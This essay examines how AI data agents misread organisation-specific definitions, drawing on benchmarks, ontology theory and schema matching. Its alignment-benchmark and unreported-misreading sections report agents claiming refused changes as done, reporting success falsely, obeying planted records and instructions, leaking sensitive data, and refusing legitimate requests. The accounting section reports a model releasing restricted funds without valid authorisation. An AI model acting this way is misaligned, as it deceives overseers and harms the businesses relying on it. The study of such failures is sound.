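*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from Berkeley and Stanford, compared three generations of OpenAI models: o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026). It tested each model as a general coding agent, which writes and runs its own programs, and in data agents designed specifically for database questions, with fixed steps for drafting and repairing queries.

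The questions came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. TAG-Bench questions require exact calculation over a database, combined with general knowledge and judgement about text. The Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) spreads the information for each question over several databases whose identifiers don't match neatly.

With o3, the purpose-built agent beat the general one on TAG-Bench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the general agent was well ahead on both TAG-Bench and DAB. On DAB, it scored more than 35 percentage points higher than it had with o3 and needed about a quarter as many turns per question. On TAG-Bench, it roughly matched expert-written queries. The purpose-built agent's score there may be too low, because its full code is not public and Patel and colleagues had to approximate it from a published prompt. That doesn't affect the general agent's improvement from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

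Patel and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each failed attempt by a coding agent and assign the failure to one of five causes. The examples below use the invented software firm.

| Cause of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task, or relied on an invalid proxy | Treats "no login in 30 days" as "inactive" |
| Wrong data source, table, field or metric | Takes revenue from the sales team's table of signed contracts |
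| Mismatched entity, join key or identifier | Counts a customer with two account numbers twice |
| Wrong filtering, aggregation, ranking or output | Adds up eleven months instead of twelve |
| Tool or command failure | The query times out |

Execution errors declined as the models improved. The first three causes in the table, which concern meaning, data source and entity, accounted for over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures. Patel and colleagues conclude that strong models now fail mainly because they lack knowledge about a particular data environment, and that this knowledge lies outside the model and changes with the data.

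Besides misread definitions, the 60% figure includes data-cleaning problems, such as failing to match a book's identifier in one database with a differently formatted identifier in another. The labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own mistakes. A model that misunderstood a question could easily misunderstand it again when explaining its mistake.

### A rising share of a falling total

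The 60% doesn't imply that GPT-5.6 Sol misreads more often than o3. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older and a newer agent each answer 100 questions. The older one gets 60 wrong, 24 of them (40%) through misreading. The newer one gets 25 wrong, 15 of them (60%) through misreading. The newer agent misreads less often, even though misreading causes a larger share of its failures. A company deciding whether to let the agent change prices should look at the number of misreadings, while their share of failures is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix next.

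The same calculation is possible with real results from *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,009 data-analysis tasks. The agent works in a file system with an average of 980 files, many on related subjects, and must work out which ones to use. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, completed 61.1% of the tasks. The researchers sorted 200 randomly chosen failures by cause, by hand, for GPT-5.5 and for a weaker model, Kimi-K2.6, in the same agent software. Multiplying each cause's share by the model's overall failure rate gives the approximate number of failures per 100 tasks.

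| Cause of failure | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the right files | 23 | 13 |
| Misunderstood the question or the data | 7 | 7 |
| Wrote the wrong analysis | 20 | 18 |
| Crash, timeout or similar | 7 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 found the right files far more often than the weaker model. It misunderstood the question or the data about as often, although misunderstanding made up a larger share of its failures (16.5% against 12%). The sample is so small that reclassifying a few cases would change this result, and the models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't track one model improving over time. Still, it suggests that an agent can get much better at finding data without getting better at understanding what somebody wants from it.

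Knowing which data to use still helps agents a lot. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents the exact location of the files they needed for the 119 hardest tasks, one GPT-5.5 agent's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 68.9%, which removed a little under half of its failures.

### Two analyses of DAB disagree

Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies that were developing data agents, then built the DAB benchmark described in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* The revised version has 104 questions. The best of the three agents they tested ran GPT-5.5 and was right on 57% of attempts.

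Their account of the failures looks quite different from Patel and colleagues'. They attribute 57% of wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a bad plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. Agents generally found the correct tables and columns, then went wrong in deciding what to compute or in computing it. Many of the implementation errors came from crude text searches, such as one for "MALE" that also matched "FEMALE".

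Much of the disagreement may come from how errors are categorised. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples of a bad plan, the agent calculates the average rating for a decade by averaging each book's average, when it should average all the individual reviews. In Patel and colleagues' scheme, this could be an aggregation error, or it could be a misunderstanding of the task, because the agent had the wrong idea of what "average rating" meant.

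The results also depend on which model labels the failures. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5, and when they relabelled the same attempts with GPT-5.4, the share of bad plans rose from 31% to 42%, though the order of the causes stayed the same. A human reviewer agreed fully with GPT-5 on 20 of 30 cases. Differences this large make Patel and colleagues' 60% a rough indication at best. The two teams also tested different models.

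Neither analysis provides much evidence about institutional definitions, because DAB contains few of them. Company data is confidential, so Ma and colleagues built the benchmark from public datasets. About 62% of its questions need specialist knowledge, but much of that knowledge is public, such as the rule that a stock's volatility must be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends. A model can learn that rule from textbooks during training, but it can't learn a particular firm's definition of "inactive" that way.

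### When extra context helps

Patel and colleagues also tested whether background notes would help GPT-5.6 Sol. They used an earlier version of DAB with 54 questions, 12 for development and 42 held out for testing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote several sets of notes using the development questions, each with a different aim, and the researchers added one set at a time to the prompt for the test questions.

The notes meant to improve accuracy raised the score by 19 percentage points, or about eight of the 42 questions. The notes meant to describe the schema were over 60 times as long. They reduced the time the agent spent exploring the databases, but accuracy dropped modestly. Patel and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied too heavily on these longer notes, or that the notes fitted the 12 development questions too closely.

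The successful notes contained no organisation-specific definitions, so the 19 points can't be credited to better definitions. The instructions for writing the notes prohibited mentioning dataset names or constants taken from the examples. The notes contain general advice on procedure. If a question is about something like a customer's intent and no column records it, the agent should read the relevant text and not just search for a keyword. It should treat a missing entry as "no" only if the table covers everyone who could have had one.

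The agent apparently had enough information to answer those extra questions and used it better once it was told to be careful. In the five-case sorting above, that is closer to a failure of competence than to a gap in the specification. It also counts somewhat against Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the remaining failures come from missing knowledge about the data environment, because the notes with the most such knowledge lowered accuracy. But the test had only 42 questions, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

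Ma and colleagues found little benefit from another kind of extra information, a file of hints they normally give agents that describes faults in the data and any specialist definitions. When they removed the file, accuracy rose by two points for one agent and one point for another, and fell by four points for the third. On one question, an agent abandoned a correct answer because a hint about mismatched identifiers, which applied to other questions, made it suspect a mistake.

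*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) found the opposite for financial indicators. In its test, which was based on company accounts, accuracy fell sharply on every type of task when the researchers removed the explicit formulas. In one error, a model failed to subtract financial expenses in the denominator of a custom indicator. Another error was confusing total equity with the equity attributable to the parent company. Definitions seem to help most when the answer depends on a convention that the agent can't work out for itself. Finance's rule on discounts fits that description better than most of DAB does.

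### Accounting work

Accounting offers a more direct test, because its terms have official or contractual meanings. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) worked with 42 accounting experts to produce 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5%. These scores probably understate performance on ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose tasks that earlier models had done badly on.

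A model judge classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. It found no tool errors and attributed between 59% and 79% of each model's failures to reasoning. The models repeatedly found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong basis, source or authorisation. For example, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a programme director's report as written authorisation from the donor. The report was genuine and the amount was correct, but a director's report does not "count as" the donor's permission, in Searle's sense.

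Another attempt shows how a misreading can survive a check. A law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense, although under its own rules they should have gone into an account for costs advanced to clients. The model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile that account with its ledger. Both showed zero, and the model concluded from the match that no adjustment was needed. It had not opened the addendum that contained the controlling rule.

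A correct figure can also rest on the wrong evidence. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test of reconciling accounts across several documents, 52% of the journal entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Instructing the model to cite its sources properly barely changed that rate.

Companies that file accounts with the SEC label their figures with concepts from the US-GAAP taxonomy, an official catalogue for American accounting. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a version with 17,688 concepts. The models were good at extracting figures from reports but struggled to link them to the right concept, and even strong ones scored close to zero when they had to choose from the entire taxonomy. Those models are now well out of date, but the task is still difficult because many concepts are similar, such as "InterestExpense" and "InterestExpenseDebt"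 (*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, 2026). A debt can also take different labels depending on whether the figure is its face amount, fair value or carrying amount (the value in the company's books).

The agent software around a model can affect accuracy as much as the model does. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents check figures in company filings against the US-GAAP taxonomy in 67 cases. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy ranged from 15.92% to 46.77% depending on the agent software. A company that upgrades its model and its agent software together can't tell which change reduced the errors.

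### Written and unwritten rules

The company Eon generates fictional companies with simulated sales, support and chat systems for testing agents. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), questions spanning several systems stated their own definitions so that no agent would lose marks for an unstated convention. Nine models scored between 42.4% and 76.8%. In the follow-up, *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), agents could run code to answer a newer set of questions whose rules were all written down, and four models answered at least 22 of 27 correctly.

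They then added eight questions that depend on a fact the agent must infer from other data, because it isn't stated in any question or document. Each agent tried each question three times. These are the scores of the same four models with code.

| Model | Rules written down (of 27) | Key fact unstated (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 |
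| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as good as the newer GPT-6 Astra when the rules were explicit, but Astra was right six times as often when they weren't. Claude Fable 5.1 did even better without running code, answering 18 of 24 questions correctly. Running code lets an agent read thousands of records, but the agent still has to work out which ones the company relies on.

One of the eight questions tests for something very close to misreading a definition. It asks for a salesperson's "committed pipeline", the value of open deals that the sales team expects to close, which each company calculates in its own way. An old report gives a committed amount for each of the salesperson's deals but not the method, so the agent has to infer the method from the rows and apply it to current data. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 12 of their attempts, with and without code.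 The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in all 24 of theirs.

This is the best evidence here that stronger models misread less, but it comes from one fictional company and eight questions. Each agent's score has an uncertainty range up to 37 percentage points wide, and nobody has measured how well people would do.

Even the strongest models failed when they had to choose between similar records. One question asked which of three renewal offers a customer had signed. Only one offer was still valid on the date of signing, but no record named it as the signed version. Another question required the agent to notice that one of two engineering roadmaps had stopped changing. Across all the agents, only one of 72 attempts at these two questions was correct, and it came from one of the weaker models. The agents running Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made fewer tool calls on these questions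 than on any others, and never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped looking once they found a plausible value.

One of the benchmark's "correct" answers is open to dispute. A customer's contract shows a service credit of 0%. On a recorded call, a salesperson promises five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to report an urgent problem, up to 15%, and admits that this is not yet in the contract. The benchmark treats 15% as the credit the customer is owed. But it is up to the organisation whether such a promise counts, and a real finance department might say that a salesperson has no authority to make it. An agent that answered 0% would then have followed the authorised definition and failed the test.

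### What a 40% violation rate includes

Eon's researchers also test agents' conduct. For *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models three times on 41 tasks in October 2026. They found violations in 918 of the 2,304 attempts that produced an answer, or 40%. Most of these violations were not misread definitions, so the 40% is not a rate of misreading.

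| Violation | Attempts | Is it a misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or record | 290 | Generally not. Typically the system refused a change and the agent reported it as done |
| Followed a planted record | 266 | Mostly deception by a false fact or instruction, but some plants contain a false rule |
| Sent sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 | Possibly, if the agent misjudged what was confidential |
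| Made a promise that no record supports | 93 | Generally not |
| Acted against a policy it had read | 13 | Not if it understood the policy |
| Refused a legitimate request | 7 | Possibly, if it misread the limits of its authority |

In one task with planted records, Slack messages indicated that a support ticket had been reopened, while the ticketing system listed it as solved. Sixteen of the 19 models accepted the messages as correct, in 47 of 57 attempts. They were wrong about the ticket's status but used "solved" and "open" in their ordinary senses.

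A planted page in the company's internal documentation came closer to changing a definition. It said that one customer's open tickets were on hold and must not be counted, so agents that followed it reported no open tickets when there were three. This plant and two others, in shared documents, each misled the models in about three-quarters of attempts. An attacker had deceived the agents, but they had also applied a counting rule without confirming that its author had the authority to set it. An outdated page written in good faith could mislead them in the same way.

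Newer models often committed fewer violations in this test, but not always. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations in 51% of its answered attempts, GPT-6 Sol in 41%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 29% and GPT-6 Astra in 22%. Part of that improvement may come from the settings, because the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning turned off and the later models with it on. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 48% in version 4.5 to 51% in version 5, then fell to 42% in version 5.5. A low violation rate didn't guarantee correct work. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but completed only 25% of its answered attempts correctly.

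### Why misreadings can go unreported

A company using an agent for real work usually lacks the answer key that a benchmark has. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) show how much difference this makes in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*. They built a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing orders, stock and staff, and gave its work to agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One policy was to buy only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but an agent instead selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern".

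The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agents received. If an agent misspells a column name, the software immediately returns an error that the agent can correct, but if it orders from the wrong vendor, the software accepts the order. The researchers found the mistakes only by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

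Groupon's and Shell's errors eventually became public because both companies reported to a regulator. Nobody outside a company sees its internal dashboards or its lists of customers who should get a discount. Staff who find an error in one may record it as a bad report or a data problem, without mentioning an AI agent, and the company has little reason to publicise it.

Public reports of AI incidents therefore probably undercount misreadings compared with failures that people notice immediately, such as a deleted database. A short list of known cases would be weak evidence that misreadings are rare. In the discount example, the 360 customers who received 20% off would be unlikely to report the mistake.

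## How can two parties use the same word, pass every check and mean different things?

In his 2010 keynote slides, *The Challenge of Semantic Integration and the Role of Ontologies*, the researcher Nicola Guarino shows two stock tables. Both have the headings "variety" and "quantity", and both list 12 of Granny Smith, 10 of Golden Delicious and 15 of Stark Delicious. A program comparing them would find a perfect match, although one records an apple producer's fruit and the other a juice producer's juice. Guarino lists other words with the same kind of hidden difference, including "service", "contract" and "customer".

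### From a word to its intended meaning

Guarino's explanation starts with a vocabulary, which is a list of words such as "active" and "customer". An interpretation sets which things each word covers, and without rules a word could cover anything. Logicians call these interpretations "models", but they are unrelated to language models.

The people who chose the words have something narrower in mind. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, calls it a conceptualisation and writes it as C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩. D is the set of things under discussion, such as a firm's accounts. W is the set of possible states those things could be in, such as every pattern of payments and logins. ℜ is a set of concepts, each of which is a function that takes a possible state and returns whatever the word covers in that state. Finance's concept of an active account may return one list in May and another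 in June, although its meaning hasn't changed. An interpretation is an intended model if, for some possible state, it assigns to every word exactly what that word's concept returns.

Nobody can convey a concept directly to a computer or a colleague, so people write rules, which logicians call axioms, to exclude wrong interpretations. For example, the rule that nothing is bigger than itself excludes some absurd readings of "bigger than". But the rules usually still allow some interpretations that their writers didn't intend.

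In an essay for the collection *Why Evaluate Ontology Technologies?* (2004), Guarino defines two measures of how well the rules fit:

precision = (number of interpretations both admitted and intended) ÷ (number admitted)

coverage = (number of interpretations both admitted and intended) ÷ (number intended)

Rules have low precision if they allow unwanted meanings and low coverage if they exclude wanted ones. Guarino's later work uses "correctness" instead of "coverage".

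### Sixteen meanings of "active"

The invented software firm's accounts fall into four kinds.

| | Login in the last 30 days | No login |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | 640 | 360 |
| Does not pay | 60 free trials | Lapsed accounts and unused trials |

"Active" either covers a kind of account or it doesn't, so the word has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible extensions, an extension being the set of things that a word covers. Suppose the firm's glossary contains two rules:

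1. An account that pays and logs in is active.
2. An account that does neither is not active.

The rules settle two of the four kinds. Four extensions remain.

| Accounts that count as active | Number | Who means this |
|---|---|---|
| Those that pay and log in | 640 | Nobody |
| Those that pay | 1,000 | Finance |
| Those that log in | 700 | The product team |
| Those that pay or log in | 1,060 | Nobody |

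Finance and the product team can both agree with every word of this glossary and still count different accounts. Guarino calls this false agreement, in which two parties accept the same statements about a term but mean different things by it.

The glossary's precision for finance is 1/4, up from 1/16 with no rules, because finance intends one of the four remaining extensions. Its coverage is 1, because the rules still admit what finance means. If somebody added a rule that every active customer has logged in within 30 days, only the 640 and the 700 would remain, and coverage for finance would drop to zero. (Each team has a single intended extension only because the example has one word and holds the accounts fixed. A real vocabulary has many intended models.)

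Two more rules leave only finance's meaning. "An account that pays without logging in is active" removes the 640 and the 700. "A free trial is not active, even if somebody uses it" removes the 1,060. The product team would object to both rules, which would reveal the disagreement.

The disagreement might stay hidden if each team wrote down only what it includes. Suppose finance adds that paying accounts with no login are active, and the product team adds that free trials with a login are active. Finance's rules then fit either 1,000 or 1,060 active accounts, and the product team's fit either 700 or 1,060. Both fit 1,060, which neither team means. If the firm merged the glossaries, software would find no contradiction and "active" would cover 1,060 accounts. Entries that only list what counts cannot contradict each other, because they are all true if everything counts. To expose the disagreement,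 at least one team has to write down what it leaves out.

### Why the usual checks miss it

A consistency check looks for contradictions, and neither team's meaning contradicts the original glossary. Guizzardi (2020), in *Ontology, Ontologies and the "I" of FAIR*, describes the same problem in databases. Two systems can allow the same data even though their designers intend different data. In his example, a transplant database needs a rule against recording one person as donor, recipient and surgeon in the same operation. He considers false agreement more dangerous than open disagreement.

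Asking each side to explain the term in its own words may not help either. A faithful paraphrase of the two rules allows the same four extensions as the rules do. An AI agent might write that active customers are "those with a current relationship with the firm". Finance would take that to mean customers who pay, and the product team customers who use the software.

Familiar words can make differences in meaning harder to notice. Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta point out in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments* (1994) that people who write formal rules rely on everyday words to convey meanings they haven't stated. If the glossary used "category X7" instead of "active", a newcomer would probably ask whether it includes free trials.

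Comparing totals reveals the disagreement in this example only by luck. If the firm had 360 free trials in use instead of 60, both teams would count 1,000 active accounts but still disagree about whether 720 accounts were active.

A distinguishing case does reveal the error. If somebody asks both teams about a customer who pays but hasn't logged in for two months, finance will call the account active and the product team won't. A reviewer who examined only the 640 accounts that pay and log in would find no disagreement. To identify which of the four meanings finance uses, the reviewer also needs to ask about a free trial, because the paying customer doesn't distinguish the meaning that gives 1,000 accounts from the one that gives 1,060.

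False agreement can be harmless. In *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies* (2025), Zaccarini and Masolo imagine a man who says "Zeus is in bad mood" whenever it is about to rain. A listener who doesn't believe in Zeus can still learn to expect rain. An agent that takes "active" to mean "logged in" would do finance's work correctly at a firm where every paying customer logs in and nobody has a free trial. It would make its first mistake when a customer paid but didn't log in. Zaccarini and Masolo warn that such mistakes can be harmful and hard to detect when people assume that a shared ontology guarantees a shared meaning.

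### How far more rules can go

Finance could settle all four kinds of account in the table by defining an account as active if and only if it pays. But the meaning of "active" would then depend on the meaning of "pays", and the customer on a usage-based plan who used nothing this month would be as hard to classify as before.

Rules also can't separate cases that the vocabulary has no words for. Guarino (2021), in *Computational Ontologies and their Logical Models*, gives an example with toy blocks where "on" is the only relation. The rules exclude every unintended model but can't distinguish some correct arrangements from incorrect ones, because "on" can't express the difference. If the firm's only terms are "pays" and "logs in", a customer whose payment the firm refunded the next day looks like any other payer. Adding "refunded" as a third property doubles the kinds of account to eight and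 raises the number of possible extensions from 16 to 256. A fourth property raises it to 65,536.

Guarino noted in 1998 that a detailed ontology is harder to develop and harder for software to reason with, while a coarse one can serve people who already agree on what the words mean. His 2021 slides criticise public vocabularies such as schema.org, whose designers keep them loose so that more people can reuse them. This increases reuse, but people who didn't already agree on a term may use it in incompatible ways.

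The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more basic reason why rules leave some cases unsettled. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this feature of general terms "open texture". However smoothly a rule works in ordinary cases, at some point its application becomes indeterminate.

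Hart traced the problem to two limits on rule-makers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so their own aims are partly unsettled. When somebody brings an electric toy car to the park, the people who wrote the rule may never have considered how much quiet they would give up for children's play. If they hadn't, they have no earlier intention to consult and have to choose now.

Open texture therefore needs a different remedy from false agreement. Finance and the product team have each decided whether free trials count as active, so a written rule can record the authorised decision. Nobody has decided whether the idle usage-based account counts as active, and a rule written before anyone understands such accounts would be partly a guess.

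Fixing a word's meaning in advance can lead to mistakes. Suppose the firm rules that any account with no payment in 30 days is inactive, then gives its hospital customers a free month during an emergency. Under the rule, they all count as inactive, so an agent sends them a discount meant to win back customers who have left. Hart called this problem "blindly prejudging" future cases. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, he saw open texture as an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its authors didn't foresee.

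He also criticised the ideal of giving a term the same meaning in every rule of a legal system, which he called the jurists' "heaven of concepts". By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't force finance and the product team to share one definition of "active" if they need the count for different purposes.

Hart thought that some questions should be settled in advance. For example, it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as the law fixes one. The firm's cut-off date for monthly revenue is similar, and an agent can apply it without much judgement. In other areas the law deliberately uses a loose standard, such as reasonable care, and leaves courts to work out what it requires in each case. The accounting test of "control" over a product is closer to this kind of standard.

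### Does the account survive its critics?

In *What Is an Ontology?* (2009), Guarino, Oberle and Staab turned Guarino's account into a formal definition. Roughly, an ontology is a logical theory whose models approximate the intended models as well as possible. In *On the Definition of 'Ontology'* (2017), Neuhaus wrote that he had long considered this the best definition available, but gave six arguments against it.

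Three of them are technical:

- The definition assumes first-order logic, a standard formal language, but most ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), whose models have a different structure. Under the definition an OWL ontology has no intended models, so the theory that fits best is a self-contradictory one, which has no models either.
- "As well as possible" is too strict. If adding a missing rule improves an ontology, the earlier version was never an ontology at all.
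- All intended models must contain exactly the same things. Anyone alive could be a subway passenger, so an ontology of subways ought to include a rule that at least 7.5 billion things exist.

These arguments weaken the definition but not the point about false agreement. The example of "active" doesn't depend on a particular logic or on what counts as an ontology, and the two teams would still disagree if the firm gained another thousand accounts.

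Neuhaus's other three arguments are about what people have in their heads. He doubts that anyone's brain could store every possible state of a subway system, as the definition seems to require. False agreement requires only that two parties would classify some case differently, so this isn't a serious problem for it.

Neuhaus's remaining objections are more serious. People's concepts are often shallow. Neuhaus knows that aspens and birches are different trees, but he couldn't tell them apart in a forest. Large ontologies are also built by many people who each understand a part, so there may be no single conceptualisation behind the whole. Finance might likewise have no view on some accounts, or its staff might hold several views. Precision and coverage then have no exact value, because nobody can specify the full set of intended models. Guarino's 2004 essay had already limited exact measurement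 to finite domains and suggested evaluating ontologies against lists of examples and counterexamples.

Two parties can accept the same rules and still give different answers about a particular case, and none of the six arguments refutes this narrower claim. Neuhaus's argument about collaboration even implies that false agreement is more likely, since it could occur between two people in finance.

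Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, proposes treating the notes that document a vocabulary as part of the ontology, alongside the words and the formal rules. Together, these should let a competent user work out the intended interpretation. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) also gives such notes a crucial role. The comment "we never count free trials" beside the firm's two rules would remove two of the four remaining extensions, although a logic checker would ignore it.

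### When one party is a language model

An AI agent can read that comment, but it has also learned meanings from a large amount of public text. If nothing in the firm's material settles what a word means, the agent is likely to default to the most common public meaning. For "active", that is probably "being used", since software companies often publish counts of "monthly active users". An agent could follow both glossary rules exactly, use logins to decide what the rules leave open, and select 700 accounts.

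The agent's selection satisfies every written rule, so training it to follow definitions more closely wouldn't prevent the error. Guarino observed in 2004 that imprecision often matters less when a community already knows what its terms mean. An AI agent can use those terms fluently without having learned what the community means by them.

If the agent consistently sorts accounts by login, it will classify 420 of them differently from finance. This is true whether or not a language model means anything by its words, which is a separate philosophical dispute.

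The public meaning of a word is sometimes the right default. Accounting standards are public, so an agent's default meaning of "revenue" may be close to the authorised definition for published accounts but further from what the sales director wants.

When somebody does supply a definition, models usually use it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) paired labels with the wrong definitions, so the prompt conflicted with what the models had learned. The models, now old, generally followed the prompt, though results varied by model and task.

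How firmly a definition is worded also affects whether a model uses it. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models word meanings that conflicted with the usual ones and asked for translations. The models used the supplied meaning in 75% of cases when the prompt said that a word "means" something, and in 57% when it said "may mean". The drop ranged from 9 to 33 percentage points across models. With the weaker wording, the models seemed to depend more on whether the rest of the sentence supported the new meaning. They often used a supplied meaning even when told to ignore it, so these percentages don't measure how well they follow instructions. Still, a glossary entry saying that active customers "generally" pay might make an agent more likely to rely on a last-login column.

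An agent can label ordinary cases correctly without using the definition it was given. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) distinguishes between the effects of the definition, the model's prior associations with the label's name, and worked examples in the prompt. When all three lead to the same label, accuracy doesn't show which one the model relied on. An agent that correctly labels all 640 accounts that pay and log in could be using finance's definition or its own default meaning of "active". The researchers separate them by reassigning the definitions, so that a model that follows the definition gives a different label from one that follows the name. The firm could try this on a copy of its data by telling the agent that "active" covers only accounts with no login. If the agent still selects the accounts that logged in, it isn't using the definition.

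## What has research on matching databases and ontologies learned about translating meaning?

Finance and the product team could both keep their definitions of "active" if an agent knew how to translate between them. Database researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, because organisations that combine separately designed databases often find that they use different names for the same thing, or the same name for different things. The research falls into two fields. Schema matching looks for corresponding elements in two database schemas, and ontology matching does the same for two ontologies.

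### Correspondences

A matcher is a program that compares two schemas or ontologies and produces a list of correspondences. Each correspondence consists of two elements and the relation between them, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two elements may be equivalent, one may be broader than the other, they may overlap, or they may be disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both.

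Knowing the relation between two elements isn't always enough to convert data from one to the other. Rahm and Bernstein (2001), in *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching*, therefore allow a correspondence to include an expression for the conversion. In their example, one customer table has separate columns for first and last names, another has a single "Contact" column, and the expression joins the two names to produce the contact. Like most earlier work, though, their survey concentrates on matchers that leave the expression out.

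Rahm and Bernstein also argue that a matcher should only propose candidates, which a user can accept, reject or change, because most schemas depend on meanings that nobody has expressed formally and often nobody has documented. If only the finance staff know that their definition governs discounts, no program can find that rule by comparing two schemas.

### The evidence that matchers use

Names are the easiest evidence to compare. A program can measure how many letters or words two column names share, which is enough to link "tracks_track-name" to "tracks". But when Steiner and Bizer (2026) tried this on music data in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, the program failed to match "imprint" with "label", as in a record label.

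Matchers can also use structure, meaning the elements around the one being matched. In one of Rahm and Bernstein's examples, "Address" contains a street, city, state and ZIP code, and "CustomerAddress" contains a street, city, US state and postal code. The contents suggest a match even where the names differ.

Data values help when the names are uninformative. Some of Steiner and Bizer's columns had names like "Attribute_1", and a language model distinguished company assets from revenue by the size of the numbers. Simpler comparisons of values fail when two sources have few values in common. Steiner and Bizer's value-based program found no correct matches for video games.

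Outside sources such as dictionaries, standard schemas and earlier matching decisions provide further clues. A dictionary could link "imprint" to "label", but it contains only public meanings, so it doesn't show whether a firm counts free trials as active.

All of these comparisons are approximate. Shvaiko and Euzenat (2005), in *A survey of schema-based matching approaches*, distinguish approximate techniques from exact ones, and logical reasoning can be exact. Suppose the product team's ontology classes a free trial in use as active, while finance's has a rule that no free trial is active. If a matcher declares the two meanings of "active" equivalent, the same trial is both active and not active. A reasoning program will detect the contradiction, and the matcher can then drop the correspondence. As with the merged glossaries, this works only if at least one team has written down what its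 definition of "active" excludes.

Different kinds of evidence can point to different matches. In *Correspondences as Decisions*, Li and Zhang (2026) give the example of a column named "figo_grade" in cancer data. Its name partly matches two candidates, "figo_stage" and "tumor_grade", and a sample of the values may not show which is correct. A cancer's stage describes how far it has spread, while its grade describes how abnormal its cells look, so the wrong choice would mix two measurements.

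### Matching two "active" columns

Suppose finance and the product team each store a yes-or-no column named "active". A matcher that compares the words inside the columns will find only "yes" and "no" in both. Since the names are also identical, the match looks perfect.

A more careful matcher would line up the rows by account number and compare the accounts that each team marks "yes". One common measure, the Jaccard overlap, divides the number of accounts in both sets by the number in at least one:

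640 ÷ (640 + 360 + 60) = 640 ÷ 1,060 ≈ 0.60

If the matcher accepts any score above 0.5, it labels the columns equivalent, although the teams disagree about 420 accounts. With a threshold of 0.7, it drops the correspondence, which suggests that the columns are unrelated. If it averages the overlap with the name similarity of 1, the score rises to 0.80 and it labels the columns equivalent again. No threshold gives the right answer, because the score measures similarity and can't identify how the columns are related.

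Two questions can show how the teams' definitions relate. Is every account that finance calls active also active for the product team, and is the reverse true? The answer to both is no, because finance counts 360 accounts that pay without logging in, and the product team counts 60 free trials. Since both teams count another 640 accounts as active, the true relation is overlap.

Even this test can go wrong if the matcher allows for errors in the data. The 60 trials are only 9% of the product team's 700 accounts. A matcher that ignores exceptions making up to 10% of accounts would classify the product team's meaning as simply narrower than finance's.

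### How well do matchers perform?

Researchers score a matcher against a reference mapping, a list of correspondences that they treat as correct. Precision is the share of the matcher's correspondences that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the matcher found. If the reference contains ten correspondences and the matcher proposes eight, six of them correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

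F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared ontology-matching systems on shared tests for two decades. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores from the 2025 campaign, which had 12 tracks and 20 systems.

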